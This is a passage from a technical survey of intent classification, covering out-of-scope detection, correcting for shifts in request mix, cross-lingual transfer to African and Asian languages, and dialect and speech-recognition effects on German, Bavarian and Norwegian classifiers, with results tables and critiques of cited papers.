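An LLM's prompt can list "out of scope" as one more option. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) compared three LLMs given this option with BERT models fine-tuned on ten examples per intent. The BERT system rejected a message as out of scope when five separately trained copies disagreed too much.

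One of their datasets contains conversations between several people and a hospital's receptionist robot, which supports eight intents. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Supported messages classified correctly (of 133) | Supported messages rejected | Out-of-scope messages caught (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67 | 63 | 23 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 87 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 116 | 4 | 1 |
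| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 119 | 5 | 7 |

BERT caught most of the out-of-scope messages, but only by rejecting nearly half of the supported ones. The LLMs almost always picked an intent, even though the prompt allowed them not to. On TV show dialogue with 30 intents, BERT again had the best out-of-scope F1, 49.4 against 38.7 for the best LLM, but again did far worse on supported messages. Human annotators scored only 62.8, so the labels are difficult.

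These are older models. In the tests by Rodrigues and Vas, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught far more of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries than RoBERTa did.

An LLM can also learn to decline without any out-of-scope data. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on five messages per intent. They showed it each message once with a list of likely intents and once with three wrong ones, where the right answer was "out of scope". On 6,492 messages from their company's live assistant, the fine-tuned model caught 69.8% of out-of-scope requests, up from 40.3% before fine-tuning. In both cases, only about half of the messages it rejected were out of scope.

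This skill seems to carry over to other deployments. Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the intent descriptions of Curekart, the health-supplement shop. It did about as well on the mattress and fantasy-cricket chatbots as models tuned with those companies' own descriptions.

As with RoBERTa and Claude on CLINC150, the best method depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. They make up about 68% of the fantasy-cricket test set, Powerplay11. An earlier LLM method caught 95.0% of them but classified only 41.1% of supported messages correctly, while Zaera and colleagues' system caught 74.8% and classified 55.7% correctly. On that test set, the earlier method gets about 78% of all messages right and Zaera and colleagues' system about 69%. If only 10% of messages were out of scope, the same rates would give 46% for the earlier method and 58% for Zaera and colleagues' system.

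### Correcting for a new mix of requests

The mix of supported intents can change too, and simple arithmetic can sometimes correct for it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intent given a message is proportional to the intent's share of all requests, multiplied by how often people with that intent write that message. If only the shares have changed, the corrected score is:

new score for intent i = old score for i × (new share of i ÷ old share of i) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all intents)

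Suppose 10% of a shop's training messages were about cancelling an order and 90% about tracking one. During a courier strike the split becomes 50/50. The classifier gives an ambiguous message a probability of 0.30 for *cancel* and 0.70 for *track*. Multiplying each probability by the ratio of the intent's new share to its training share gives 0.30 × 50/10 = 1.50 and 0.70 × 50/90 = 0.39. Dividing by their sum gives *cancel* 1.50/1.89 = 0.79, so the prediction switches from *track* to *cancel* without changing the classifier's weights.

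The old shares are those in the training data, and they may never have matched real traffic. CLINC150 has the same number of training queries for each intent, so a classifier trained on it may need this correction from the start.

The shop can estimate the new shares without labels, using the method of Lipton, Wang and Smola from the first section. Say that on old test data the classifier predicted *cancel* for 80% of real cancellations and 5% of tracking requests. During the strike it predicts *cancel* for 42.5% of all messages. If q is the true share of cancellations, then:

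0.80q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.425, so q = 0.50

With more intents, the shop solves one such equation for each. The estimate becomes unstable if the classifier often confuses two intents. If the two rates were 45% and 40% instead of 80% and 5%, an error of one percentage point in the share of *cancel* predictions would shift q by 20 percentage points. The method therefore works poorly for finely divided intent lists like Banking77's unless the classifier is very accurate.

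The method also fails if people start phrasing the same request differently. Suppose the mix is still 10/90, but new customers word their tracking requests in a way that makes the classifier label 20% of them *cancel*. It now predicts *cancel* for 26% of messages, and the equation gives q = 0.28. The shop would conclude that cancellations had almost tripled and raise every *cancel* score, which would produce even more false cancellations. The shop can't distinguish this from a real rise using unlabelled predictions alone, because either could produce the same 26%.

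Poor calibration causes a similar error. If only 10% of messages in the old data with a *cancel* score of 0.30 were really cancellations, the corrected score should be 0.50, not 0.79. The method can't handle a new intent, because the formula divides by the intent's old share, which is zero.

### What a few hundred labels can fix

If the classifier still usually ranks the right intent first and gives its wrong answers lower confidence, the team only needs to set a new threshold, using 200 to 500 labelled messages per group. The team can also use these labels to see how many messages the threshold would reject. If staff can't handle that many, as would be the case for the Oromo tweets, the classifier needs training on the new wording. A new mix of requests may need no labelled messages, but labelling a couple of hundred would show whether the phrasing has also changed.

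Measuring how well a classifier detects out-of-scope requests often takes more labelled messages, because these requests can be rare. If 5% of traffic is out of scope, 300 random messages contain about 15 such requests, too few to reliably tell a detector that catches 70% of them from one that catches 90%. The team can find more by labelling messages on which the classifier had low confidence, but that sample will miss out-of-scope requests that the classifier assigned to a supported intent with high confidence.

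## New languages and cultures

Setting a separate threshold for Tamil or Somali only makes sense if the classifier can process those languages. Suppose the bank opens in Indonesia with thousands of labelled English messages and no labelled Indonesian ones. An encoder pretrained only on English would be nearly useless for Indonesian messages. A multilingual encoder, pretrained on text in many languages, may classify them correctly without any Indonesian labels. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. How well it works varies greatly between languages and encoders.

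### How English labels can work in another language

A multilingual encoder such as XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) uses one vocabulary and one set of weights for about 100 languages. In pretraining, it learns to fill in hidden words in text from all of them. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages often get similar vectors, probably because the languages share these weights and have some names, numbers and borrowed words in common. LaBSE, another multilingual encoder, was also trained on pairs of translations, specifically to give both sentences in a pair similar vectors.

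Training on English sets the head's weights using English vectors. Say an English message has the vector h and its Indonesian translation has the vector h + d. If the right intent i beats a rival j by zᵢ − zⱼ in English, then in Indonesian:

lead of i over j = (zᵢ − zⱼ) + (wᵢ − wⱼ) · d

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the two intents' rows in W. The classifier still classifies the message correctly if the correct intent's lead over every other intent stays positive. In the first section, the bank's top-up question scored 3.0 for *failed top-up* and 2.0 for *reverted top-up*, a lead of 1.0. If d lowers the first score by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.3, *failed top-up* still scores highest, but its share drops from 0.69 to 0.54. If d moves both scores twice as far, *reverted top-up* scores 0.4 higher than *failed top-up*, and the classifier gets the message wrong.

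The two vectors don't have to be close together. If d points in a direction that the head doesn't use to tell intents apart, the extra term is near zero however large d is.

### Too little text and too many pieces

Transfer usually fails when the model has read too little of the language. Yu, Xu and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence, though with LLMs instead of encoders. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, continued the pretraining of several small LLMs on ordinary text in 20 African languages, plus some code and mathematics. The models saw no intent labels during this stage. One of the tests was *INJONGO* (Yu, Alabi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of requests in 16 African languages under 40 intents. With five labelled examples in the prompt, versions of Qwen3.5-4B had these accuracies, in percent:

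| Extra pretraining | Hausa | Oromo | Lingala | Twi | Ewe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 22.7 | 42.9 | 29.0 | 17.1 |
| 20 African languages | 86.8 | 64.7 | 42.5 | 25.2 | 13.2 |
| "50Langs" version | 86.8 | 65.2 | 70.5 | 60.3 | 47.6 |

Hausa and Oromo were among the 20 languages, and accuracy in Oromo nearly tripled. Accuracy stayed level or fell in Lingala, Twi and Ewe, which were not among the 20. The version with wider language coverage raised accuracy in all three by at least 28 points. The extra training lowered accuracy in English from 88.1% to 81.7% in the 20-language version and to 83.7% in the wider one.

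The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text exists in it. Oromo has about 46 million speakers, but Yu, Xu and colleagues found only 93 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Oromo text, compared with 2.9 billion for Swahili. Newer models still do worse in languages with little text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 scored almost 99% in the best-resourced languages on a test where guessing gets 50%. In the languages with the least text, every model tested scored between 60% and 69%.

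The other common explanation is that models keep words whole in languages that were common in their training text but split words from other languages into short pieces. A piece of two or three letters means little on its own, so the model has to work out the word from pieces that also occur in unrelated words. Splitting also makes the input longer, which can push it past the model's limit. *The African Language Tax* (2026) found that Amharic text takes 7.4 times as many pieces as English with GPT-4o's vocabulary, but only 2.5 times as many with Gemma 4's. At the higher ratio, an English message of 12 pieces would take about 89 in Amharic, and a classifier that reads at most 64 pieces would miss the end of it.

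Still, splitting seems to matter less than the amount of text in a language. GPT-4o's vocabulary splits both Wolof and Swahili into about 1.5 times as many pieces as English. On INJONGO with no examples, GPT-4o got 84.5% of Swahili requests right but only 43.7% of Wolof ones. It got 76.0% right in Amharic, despite the splitting.

### Parcel queries in Chinese, Indonesian and Thai

He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthetic to Native*, tested transfer with data from J&T Express, a delivery company. They selected about 30,000 customer queries from 600,000 service records and sorted them into 17 intents, such as *pickup booking* and *invoice request*. They trained classifiers on the English, Spanish and Arabic queries, then tested them on 674 queries in each of three new languages, with no labels or translated training data in those languages. These are the accuracies on what they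 call native queries, in percent:

| Model | Training languages | Chinese | Indonesian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 91.4 | 65.1 | 51.6 | 18.8 |
| XLM-R | 91.9 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 82.6 |
| mmBERT | 93.2 | 87.5 | 89.9 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 93.1 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 84.9 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 93.5 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 93.9 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 86.4 |

The first three models are multilingual encoders with a classification head. The others are small LLMs that He and colleagues fine-tuned to output the code for the correct intent.

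The best and worst models differ by only 2.5 points on the training languages but by 67.5 points on Thai. A team that tested mBERT in English, Spanish and Arabic would have had no warning that it would fail on four out of five Thai queries. The ranking also changes between languages. Qwen 3 is second best in Chinese but worse than XLM-R in Indonesian.

Gemma 3 1B's results are good evidence that one training run can serve several languages. Its performance barely dropped in Chinese, but its error rate was about 14% in Thai, compared with about 6% in the training languages. It did slightly worse on rare intents, with a macro-F1 of 83.9 in Thai. A courier might accept the Thai error rate, but a filter for harmful requests might need a lower one.

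He and colleagues also tried three commercial LLMs with a few examples in the prompt. The LLMs scored between 90.9% and 92.2% on the training languages, below the fine-tuned Gemma. There are no published scores for them in Chinese, Indonesian or Thai, although a company with no labels in a new language would want that comparison most.

### Translated and native test queries

He and colleagues also ran every model on machine-translated queries. They concluded that translated test sets "substantially overestimate performance" on native ones, but their results support a weaker claim. For the 17 intents, accuracy was higher on translated queries in all 18 combinations of model and language, but by an average of only 1.5 points and at most 3.3. When they grouped the intents into 13 broader ones, mBERT did 3.3 points better on native Chinese queries, and XLM-R did 1.5 points better on native Thai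 ones.

With 674 queries, a single score near 90% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. Nearly all the gaps are in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all the models were scored on the same tests.

Before translating, He and colleagues kept only queries that GPT and Gemini both classified correctly. Removing the hard queries could easily raise accuracy by a point or two on its own, so translation may not be the cause of the higher accuracy.

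It is also unclear how many of the native queries customers wrote themselves. He and colleagues describe them as customer traffic, but they also describe a set in which staff rewrote machine translations into everyday phrasing. Their one published example starts from the English question "Do you have an API for automating shipments?", and the native Chinese version asks the same thing about sending parcels. If many of the native queries were rewritten translations, the test measures natural phrasing but not what Chinese customers would have asked unprompted. The machine translation in this example also loses the clue that the question is about parcels, because it uses a word for "mail" that usually means email.

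### One English classifier in 30 languages

Transfer looks very different with a much weaker classifier. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, Basu (2026) wanted AI agents to reuse a stored plan when a user rephrases a request, which requires recognising that the intent is the same. Basu trained a multilingual encoder on 160 English examples, eight for each of 20 intents, and tested it in 30 other languages. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% in Burmese to 54.0% in Czech and averaged 37.7%.

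The classifier scored only 55.4% in English, so the change of language only partly explains these low scores. Compared with English, its score fell very little in Czech, 44 points in Burmese, and about 18 points on average across the new languages. The task was already hard in English because the intents are very broad. Finding a recipe, getting directions and recommending a film all count as the same intent, and eight examples can't cover that range. With 16 examples per intent, a similar English-only classifier improved from 55.3% to 62.6%.

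Basu suggests that languages with distinct scripts and distant grammar are harder. The low scores for Tamil (12.5%) and Malayalam (13.5%) fit this, but Georgian, Khmer and Lao also have their own scripts and scored between 45.5% and 49.0%. Swahili scored only 13.0%, even though it uses the Latin alphabet.

The test is rough. GPT-4o translated the requests with only spot checks, so some of the errors in Burmese may come from the translation. One person assigned all the labels. Each language has 200 requests, which gives a margin of error of about seven points either way for Czech. The English score comes from a larger test set. The result shows that transfer can fail badly in some languages, but it is weak evidence of how a well-trained classifier would perform in them.

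### Sixteen African languages

Yu, Alabi and colleagues built INJONGO without translating requests. For each of 16 languages, they recruited three people to write 80 requests for each of 40 intents. The writers adapted English sentences from CLINC150 to local life. For example, a Xhosa writer turned "please send ten dollars from bank of america to capital one" into a request to transfer 200 rand between FNB and Absa, two South African banks.

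The dataset makes it possible to compare ways of serving the same users. The first three columns of figures below use AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder that had already read text in all 16 languages. The English labels are 4,000 sentences from CLINC150, and the local labels are 2,240 requests in the language itself. The last two columns are GPT-4o with no labelled examples in the prompt and with 160. All figures are accuracies in percent:

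| Language | English labels | English labels, request translated | Local labels | GPT-4o, none | GPT-4o, 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 85.2 | 87.7 | 98.1 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| Amharic | 84.7 | 86.7 | 95.5 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Yoruba | 52.5 | 81.2 | 97.7 | 77.0 | 87.7 |
| Oromo | 39.6 | 34.4 | 88.3 | 59.3 | 83.3 |
| Ewe | 37.8 | 62.5 | 90.4 | 15.1 | 64.5 |
| Wolof | 36.0 | 59.1 | 96.2 | 43.7 | 81.1 |
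| Average of all 16 | 58.7 | 75.1 | 93.7 | 65.1 | 83.2 |

The encoder can clearly process Wolof, because the classifier labels 96.2% of Wolof requests correctly when trained on Wolof labels. When trained on English labels, it gets only 36.0% right. Transfer therefore also requires the encoder to represent Wolof requests similarly enough to English ones for a head trained on English to classify them, and in this case it often didn't.

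More English labels wouldn't have helped much. The average rose from 49.4% with 25 English examples per intent to 57.1% with 50, but only to 58.7% with 100. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences between CLINC150's sentences and INJONGO's, since the same writers produced the local labels and the test requests. Even so, a 35-point average gap is a strong reason to collect labels in languages like these. One classifier trained on all 17 languages, including English, averaged 94.4% on the African languages, slightly better than the separate classifiers, so a company doesn't need a separate model for each language.

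### Translating, retrieving or prompting

A company with only English labels can translate each incoming request into English before classifying it. On INJONGO, this raised accuracy by 16 points on average. It helped most where direct transfer was weak, as in Yoruba, but only if the translation system covered the language. In Oromo, it lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 34.4%. Translating every request also adds delay and cost.

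The company could instead translate its training data once and fine-tune on the result. The labels stay the same, and the live system needs no translator. Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing* for a chatbot that explains the predictions of AI models. Gemini translated about 1,100 English training questions with 11 intents into German, Russian, Chinese and Telugu, and native speakers corrected the translations. Fine-tuned BERT models did about as well as three prompted LLMs with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and better in Chinese, German and Telugu. But the test has only 109 questions, and they are also translations, which gives a classifier trained on translated language an advantage it wouldn't have with real users.

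Retrieval needs no training at all. Bhalla and Huang (2025), in *Intent Classification on Low-Resource Languages with Query Similarity Search*, stored labelled MASSIVE queries in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Japanese. For a query in a new language, their system finds the 31 nearest stored queries and takes the most common label. These are its accuracies next to those of the alternatives, in percent:

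| Method | Swahili | Urdu | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE, nearest queries | 48.6 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| LaBSE, classification head | 70.2 | 73.6 | 77.1 |
| XLM-R, nearest queries | 11.9 | 49.3 | 56.1 |
| XLM-R, classification head | 14.5 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Translation into English, then RoBERTa with a head | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.6 |

Retrieval with LaBSE scored more than 20 points lower than a head on the same frozen encoder. The formula for d suggests one reason is that a head can ignore directions that only reflect a message's language, while cosine similarity weights every direction equally. The head may also have had more labelled data, as Bhalla and Huang don't specify which queries it was trained on. Adding languages to the store made little difference when the target language wasn't among them.

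XLM-R failed almost completely in Swahili with either method, while LaBSE did not. XLM-R can learn Swahili, since it reached 96.7% when fine-tuned on INJONGO's Swahili requests. LaBSE probably did better because its training on translations had already matched the languages more closely. With LaBSE, translating the request made hardly any difference in Swahili and Urdu and lowered accuracy in Indonesian. Translation therefore mainly helps when the encoder aligns the language poorly.

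Prompting an LLM avoids the problem of a head trained on English vectors, but the LLM still has to understand the language. *INJONGO*'s abstract gives GPT-4o's average accuracy as 70.6%. The detailed results are 65.1% with no examples, 71.6% with five and 83.2% with 160, so accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. In Ewe, the examples raised accuracy by about 50 points. These examples still have to be labeled, even though they don't require training.

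GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do better. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), GPT-4.1 averages 84.4% on intents in 14 African languages and Gemini 2.0 Flash 82.5%. These exclude Ewe and Twi, which are among the harder INJONGO languages. On the same 14, GPT-4o with no examples averages 69.2% and the encoder with local labels 93.9%. The prompts may have differed, so the model may not account for all of GPT-4.1's 15-point improvement over GPT-4o. Among open models, Gemma 3 27B averages 55.2%.

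INJONGO's English part is a poor baseline because it consists of sentences that the writers produced for practice, and GPT-4o did better in Swahili than on those. The gap of more than nine points to the fine-tuned encoder is therefore more informative than the 3.4-point difference between GPT-4.1's scores in English (87.8%) and in African languages. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both came out in early 2025, and today's best models may well have closed some of the gap to the encoder.

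### Culture apart from language

A bank that moves from London to Lagos can keep using English and still find that its classifier doesn't fit, most obviously because people ask for different things. Many Kenyans keep money in a phone account and withdraw cash from a local agent. An intent list written in London has no intent for a customer whose agent ran out of cash. Basu mentions that requests about regional payment methods could reasonably belong to more than one of the 20 intents. INJONGO can't show how common such requests are, because its 40 intents were chosen from an American dataset to suit African settings and the same number of requests was collected for each.

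INJONGO covers local names and institutions. Unfamiliar names should usually be a minor problem for intent classification, because the surrounding words indicate the intent. A classifier can recognize a request to transfer money from FNB to Absa even if neither bank appeared in its training data. Classification is harder when the name itself expresses the action, as in "Can you M-Pesa me 500 shillings?", which uses the name of Kenya's best-known phone payment service as a verb.

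Yu, Alabi and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of local content. They trained the same encoder on two sets of English sentences and tested both versions on the 16 African languages. One set came from CLINC150. The other was the practice set, in which the African writers had used local foods, places and banks. Average accuracies, in percent, were:

| English examples per intent | CLINC150 | Practice set | CLINC150, requests translated | Practice set, requests translated |
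|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 16.1 | 11.9 | 40.9 |
| 25 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 71.2 | 70.6 |

The abstract presents this as an advantage of African over Western-centred sentences, but the paper reports that the advantage appears only at ten examples per intent and is gone by 25. Random guessing among 40 intents gives 2.5% accuracy, so with ten examples the CLINC150 version had barely started to learn when given the requests directly. At that stage, a small difference between training sets can determine whether a model gets past guessing. The practice set also came from the people who wrote the test requests, so shared habits of phrasing could have helped as much as shared culture. For a company with at least 25 examples per intent, this experiment gives no reason to replace them with more local ones.

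Indirect requests could cause more trouble. J&T's list has one intent for reporting a damaged parcel without asking for compensation and another for claiming compensation. Take the message "The vase arrived in pieces, and it was a gift for my mother." One customer may only want the company to know. Another may think it rude to mention money and expect the company to offer it. If the second habit is more common in a new country, a classifier trained elsewhere will label many claims as reports. Polite greetings and apologies can also obscure a request, and an apology for writing again may look like a complaint about the service. None of the test sets in this section deliberately varies directness or politeness, so none measures how much either affects accuracy.

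The same word can also need different labels in two countries, as "charge" does at the bank and the scooter-hire firm. In Spain, *factura* is the everyday word for a bill, but in Mexico it usually means an official tax document that customers have to request. "I have a problem with my *factura*" might therefore be a fee dispute in Madrid and an invoice request in Mexico City, and J&T's list has an intent for each. The classifier needs the customer's country to choose between them, so even a perfect translation wouldn't be enough.

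There is little evidence on culture alone because nearly every dataset that varies culture also varies language. A cleaner test would give one classifier requests that Nigerian, Indian and British customers, for example, chose themselves and wrote in standard English. Using standard English would keep dialect, which the next section covers, from affecting the result. INJONGO's writers and the participants in BEA's survey didn't choose their own requests.

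A recent result from fact-checking suggests that language may often be a bigger obstacle than culture. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on checking claims from African cultural news. The model scored 97.5 in English and an average of 82 in ten African languages. If the claims were equally difficult in each language, the model had little trouble with the cultural subject in English, and the change of language lowered its score. But an intent classifier may also have to infer what a polite customer has left unsaid, which checking a claim against evidence doesn't require.

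## Dialects, non-native speakers and speech recognition

Dialect speakers and language learners use a language that the classifier already supports, so a company may not notice that it has a new group of users. A bank in Munich, for example, will get some messages in Bavarian and some from people who are still learning German. Most of these customers want the same things as other customers, but they word their requests differently and, on the phone, sound different.

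When dialect speakers and non-native speakers type requests, unfamiliar spellings can break words into pieces that give the encoder very little information. When they phone, automatic speech recognition (ASR) can transcribe the request incorrectly before it reaches the classifier.

### A reminder in German and Bavarian

Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025), in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, give a pair of sentences that both mean "Remind me to call Stephanie on Tuesday":

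- German: *Erinnere mich Stephanie am Dienstag anzurufen*
- Bavarian: *Erinner mi d Stephanie am Dienstag ozumruafa*

Bavarian has no standard spelling, so people write it roughly as they say it. An encoder might split the standard German *anzurufen* ("to call") into *an*, *zu* and *rufen*, which are all common German words, but split a Bavarian spelling of it, *ozumruafa*, into *o*, *zum*, *ru* and *afa*. Of these four pieces, only *zum* is a German word, and it means "to the".

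A classifier would probably still recognize this request, because *Erinner*, *Stephanie* and *am Dienstag* point to a reminder. Short commands contain fewer such clues. "Show all alarms" is *Zeige alle Wecker* in German and *Zoag alle Wegga* in Bavarian, and the two versions share only the word *alle*.

Speaking the command aloud avoids the spelling problem, but a speech recogniser may transcribe the dialect wrongly. When Blaschke and colleagues played *Zoag alle Wegga* to Whisper large-v3, it produced *Zwerg-Olewecke*. *Zwerg* means "dwarf", and only the *wecke* at the end resembles the word for "alarms".

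### German text classifiers on Bavarian

Blaschke and colleagues fine-tuned four multilingual text encoders on 2,468 German requests from MASSIVE, covering ten intents. They then tested them on German requests and Bavarian translations from both MASSIVE and xSID. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Encoder | MASSIVE, German | MASSIVE, Bavarian | xSID, German | xSID, Bavarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
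| mBERT | 94.1 | 62.8 | 83.5 | 65.0 |
| mDeBERTa | 93.5 | 56.8 | 79.0 | 54.4 |
| XLM-R base | 92.9 | 62.3 | 78.6 | 57.0 |
| XLM-R large | 91.8 | 56.9 | 85.9 | 59.0 |
| Average | 93.1 | 59.7 | 81.8 | 58.8 |

On MASSIVE, the average error rate rose from 6.9% in German to 40.3% in Bavarian. XLM-R did worse on Bavarian than on the Thai parcel queries in the previous section, even though it had no labelled Thai examples to train on. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a dialect can be harder for a classifier than a foreign language. XLM-R's pretraining included Thai but not Bavarian.

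The gap between German and Bavarian looks smaller on xSID only because the German scores are lower there. The Bavarian average is about 59% on both datasets. The German scores are lower partly because xSID has a different mix of requests from the training data. Adding a song to a playlist, booking a restaurant and finding a film screening make up 28% of the xSID test but less than 4% of the training data.

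mBERT is the only one of the four whose pretraining included Bavarian text. It has the best Bavarian score on both datasets, though on MASSIVE it leads XLM-R base by only half a point.

### When transcription helps

For the speech tests, a woman in her twenties who speaks both varieties natively read the xSID requests aloud in a quiet room, once in German and once in Bavarian. Because the voice and microphone were the same, differences between speakers can't explain the results. But the test covers only one person's Bavarian, without the hesitations and background noise of a real call. She also wrote the Bavarian translations, so the text scores for xSID depend on her spelling.

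These are accuracies on xSID, in percent. The transcript rows average the four text encoders:

| System | German | Bavarian |
|---|---|---|
| Written requests, average of four text encoders | 81.8 | 58.8 |
| Transcripts from Whisper tiny | 69.5 | 41.9 |
| Transcripts from XLS-R 300M | 75.8 | 48.1 |
| Transcripts from Whisper large-v3 | 80.8 | 61.4 |
| Audio directly, Whisper small | 80.3 | 69.2 |
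| Audio directly, Whisper large-v3 | 82.7 | 72.5 |

With Whisper large-v3, the text classifiers did slightly better on transcripts of spoken Bavarian than on written Bavarian, even though Whisper doesn't support the dialect. This is because Whisper's transcripts drift towards standard German when its output language is set to German. One half of Whisper encodes the sound, and the other half writes the text one piece at a time, favouring words that commonly follow each other in the output language. XLS-R, by contrast, converts sounds to letters regardless of whether they form likely words.

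For example, the Bavarian for "Show me all reminders" is *Zoag ma olle Erinnerungen*. Whisper large-v3 wrote *Zeug mir alle Erinnerungen*, which means "Beget me all reminders", while XLS-R wrote *zorgmal olle erinnerungen*. Whisper got the verb wrong, but the rest of its version consists of German words that the classifier saw in training.

The effect was much stronger in Swiss German. Blaschke and colleagues trained the same text encoders to sort German sentences into ten topics and tested them on eight Swiss dialects. Average accuracy fell from 54.0% on German text to 43.7% on written Swiss German, but was 52.7% on Whisper large-v3's transcripts of spoken Swiss German.

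A standard ASR evaluation could easily underrate Whisper's Swiss German transcripts as input for a German intent classifier. Their word error rate was 75% against the Swiss German spelling of the same sentences, but 24% against the German versions. The first comparison counts *heute* as an error when the speaker says *hüt* ("today"), although a German classifier needs the German word.

### Bad transcripts and correct intents

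Even bad transcripts can contain enough information for intent classification. A native German speaker checked Whisper large-v3's transcripts of 125 Bavarian requests. Only 20.0% kept the meaning, but 56.8% contained correctly spelled keywords that indicated the intent. The text classifiers labelled 59.9% of them correctly.

The word error rate on these 125 requests was 81%. If the errors had fallen evenly on all words, a given keyword would have been recognized correctly only about one time in five. Word error rate is a poor guide to how many intents a classifier will get wrong, because it gives every word the same weight, while the intent often depends on one or two.

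The white noise in Rodrigues and Vas's test affected everybody's words more or less at random, but dialect errors are more likely to repeat. If ASR transcribes *Wegga* incorrectly once, it may well do so again, so asking the customer to repeat the request may not help.

Identifying the right intent is also not always enough for an assistant to act on a request. Whisper large-v3 transcribed a Bavarian request to add a reminder for four o'clock this afternoon as *Stell mal Erinnerung für Heidumphiri Namidogai*. The first four words are clearly a request for a reminder, but the time is unintelligible, so the assistant would still have to ask for it.

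### Classifying the audio directly

Systems that classified speech directly, without a transcript, got the best results on Bavarian. Blaschke and colleagues attached a classification head to a speech encoder and fine-tuned both on recordings of the German training requests. For each speech model, they compared direct classification with text encoders that classified the model's transcripts. Direct classification scored 5.6 to 17.9 points higher on Bavarian, averaged over the text encoders. On German, the two approaches were about equal, except with the smallest model.

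A likely explanation is that similar sounds produce similar input to a speech encoder. *Wecker* and *Wegga* sound alike, but a text encoder may split the two spellings into completely different pieces.

Model size complicates the comparison. Whisper large-v3's encoder has about twice as many parameters as XLM-R large. Whisper small, which is about the size of the smaller text encoders, still beat all four of them on Bavarian. But Whisper medium scored only 62.6%, below both Whisper small and mBERT. Nothing obvious explains why the medium model did worse than the small one, so differences of a few points probably mean little here.

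A well-chosen combination of ASR and text encoder also comes close. mBERT reached 69.6% on transcripts from Whisper large-v3-turbo, a faster version of the large model. With 412 test requests, the margin of error is about four points either way, not counting variation among Bavarian speakers. A company with years of chat logs and no labelled recordings might reasonably accept a possible three-point loss.

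Another option is to train the text classifier on ASR transcripts, which contain typical recognition mistakes. The results were mixed. With Whisper tiny's transcripts, mDeBERTa's accuracy on Bavarian rose by 9.4 points, from a very low 30.3%. With XLS-R's transcripts, mBERT's accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The training transcripts came from German speech, and ASR makes different mistakes on German than on Bavarian.

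### Remedies for written dialect

*Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025) tested several ways to improve text classifiers. Its starting model, mDeBERTa fine-tuned on about 44,000 English requests from xSID, got 73.5% of intents right on average across three Bavarian test sets.

The German-trained mDeBERTa scored only 54.4% on xSID's Bavarian requests, even though German is much closer to Bavarian than English is. The test sets and intent lists differ somewhat, but most of the difference is probably because the English training set was about 18 times larger and came from the same source as the test requests. A company with a large set of well-matched labels in one language shouldn't assume that a small set in a closer language will work better.

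The researchers then added training tasks based on Bavarian text. The best version, which reached 78.6% accuracy, first learned to fill in hidden words and mark names in Bavarian, then learned intents from the English requests. Training on Bavarian grammar and English intents at the same time lowered accuracy to 48.9%, while learning the grammar first left it almost unchanged at 73.8%. The researchers suggest that learning intents last helps because no other task can then change the weights the model uses for them.

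Even the best version was sensitive to the choice of words and spelling. It gave these predictions for three translations of "Delete all alarms":

- Munich, *streich olle wecka*: add to a playlist
- Upper Bavaria, *Lösch olle Wegga*: cancel an alarm
- South Tyrol, *tua olle Wecker weck*: set an alarm

Only the second label is correct. The same model gave all three, so a single score for "Bavarian" can hide large differences between its speakers.

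Translated requests also made the model look more accurate than it was on natural ones. The model without extra tasks scored 77.7% on xSID requests translated into the Upper Bavarian dialect, but 60.8% on requests that speakers from the same region made up themselves. The best version scored about seven or eight points higher on the additional test sets, but still misclassified roughly three in ten of the natural requests.

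*Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?* (Blaschke, Körner and Plank, 2025) compared remedies on Norwegian, using 5,500 test requests in one written standard and ten dialect translations. The simplest method adds spelling mistakes to the training data. A script picks some words in each training sentence and deletes a letter, inserts one, or does both. The encoder then splits familiar words into unfamiliar pieces during training, much as it does with dialect text. The labels stay the same, and nobody has to write or label any dialect text.

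They applied this to English training requests that had been machine-translated into Norwegian. Changing 20% of the words raised the accuracy of three encoders from 96.2–96.7% to 97.2–97.5%, a gain of about one point that removed between a quarter and a third of the errors.

Auxiliary tasks helped less. Adding grammar or name-finding tasks changed accuracy by −1.3 to +0.6 points. Training the classifier to identify dialect and intent at the same time lowered accuracy by 11 points when the intent data was English, possibly because identifying a dialect depends on spelling differences that an intent classifier should ignore.

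Their third method, layer swapping, combines two networks that had learned intents, one from English requests and the other from about 3,000 Norwegian requests, mostly in dialect. The researchers took the English network and replaced its word-piece vectors and the first two of its 12 layers with those of the Norwegian network. On the Norwegian test, the English network scored 92.0%, the Norwegian network 93.4% and the combined network 96.4%. The combined network also stayed above 99% in English.

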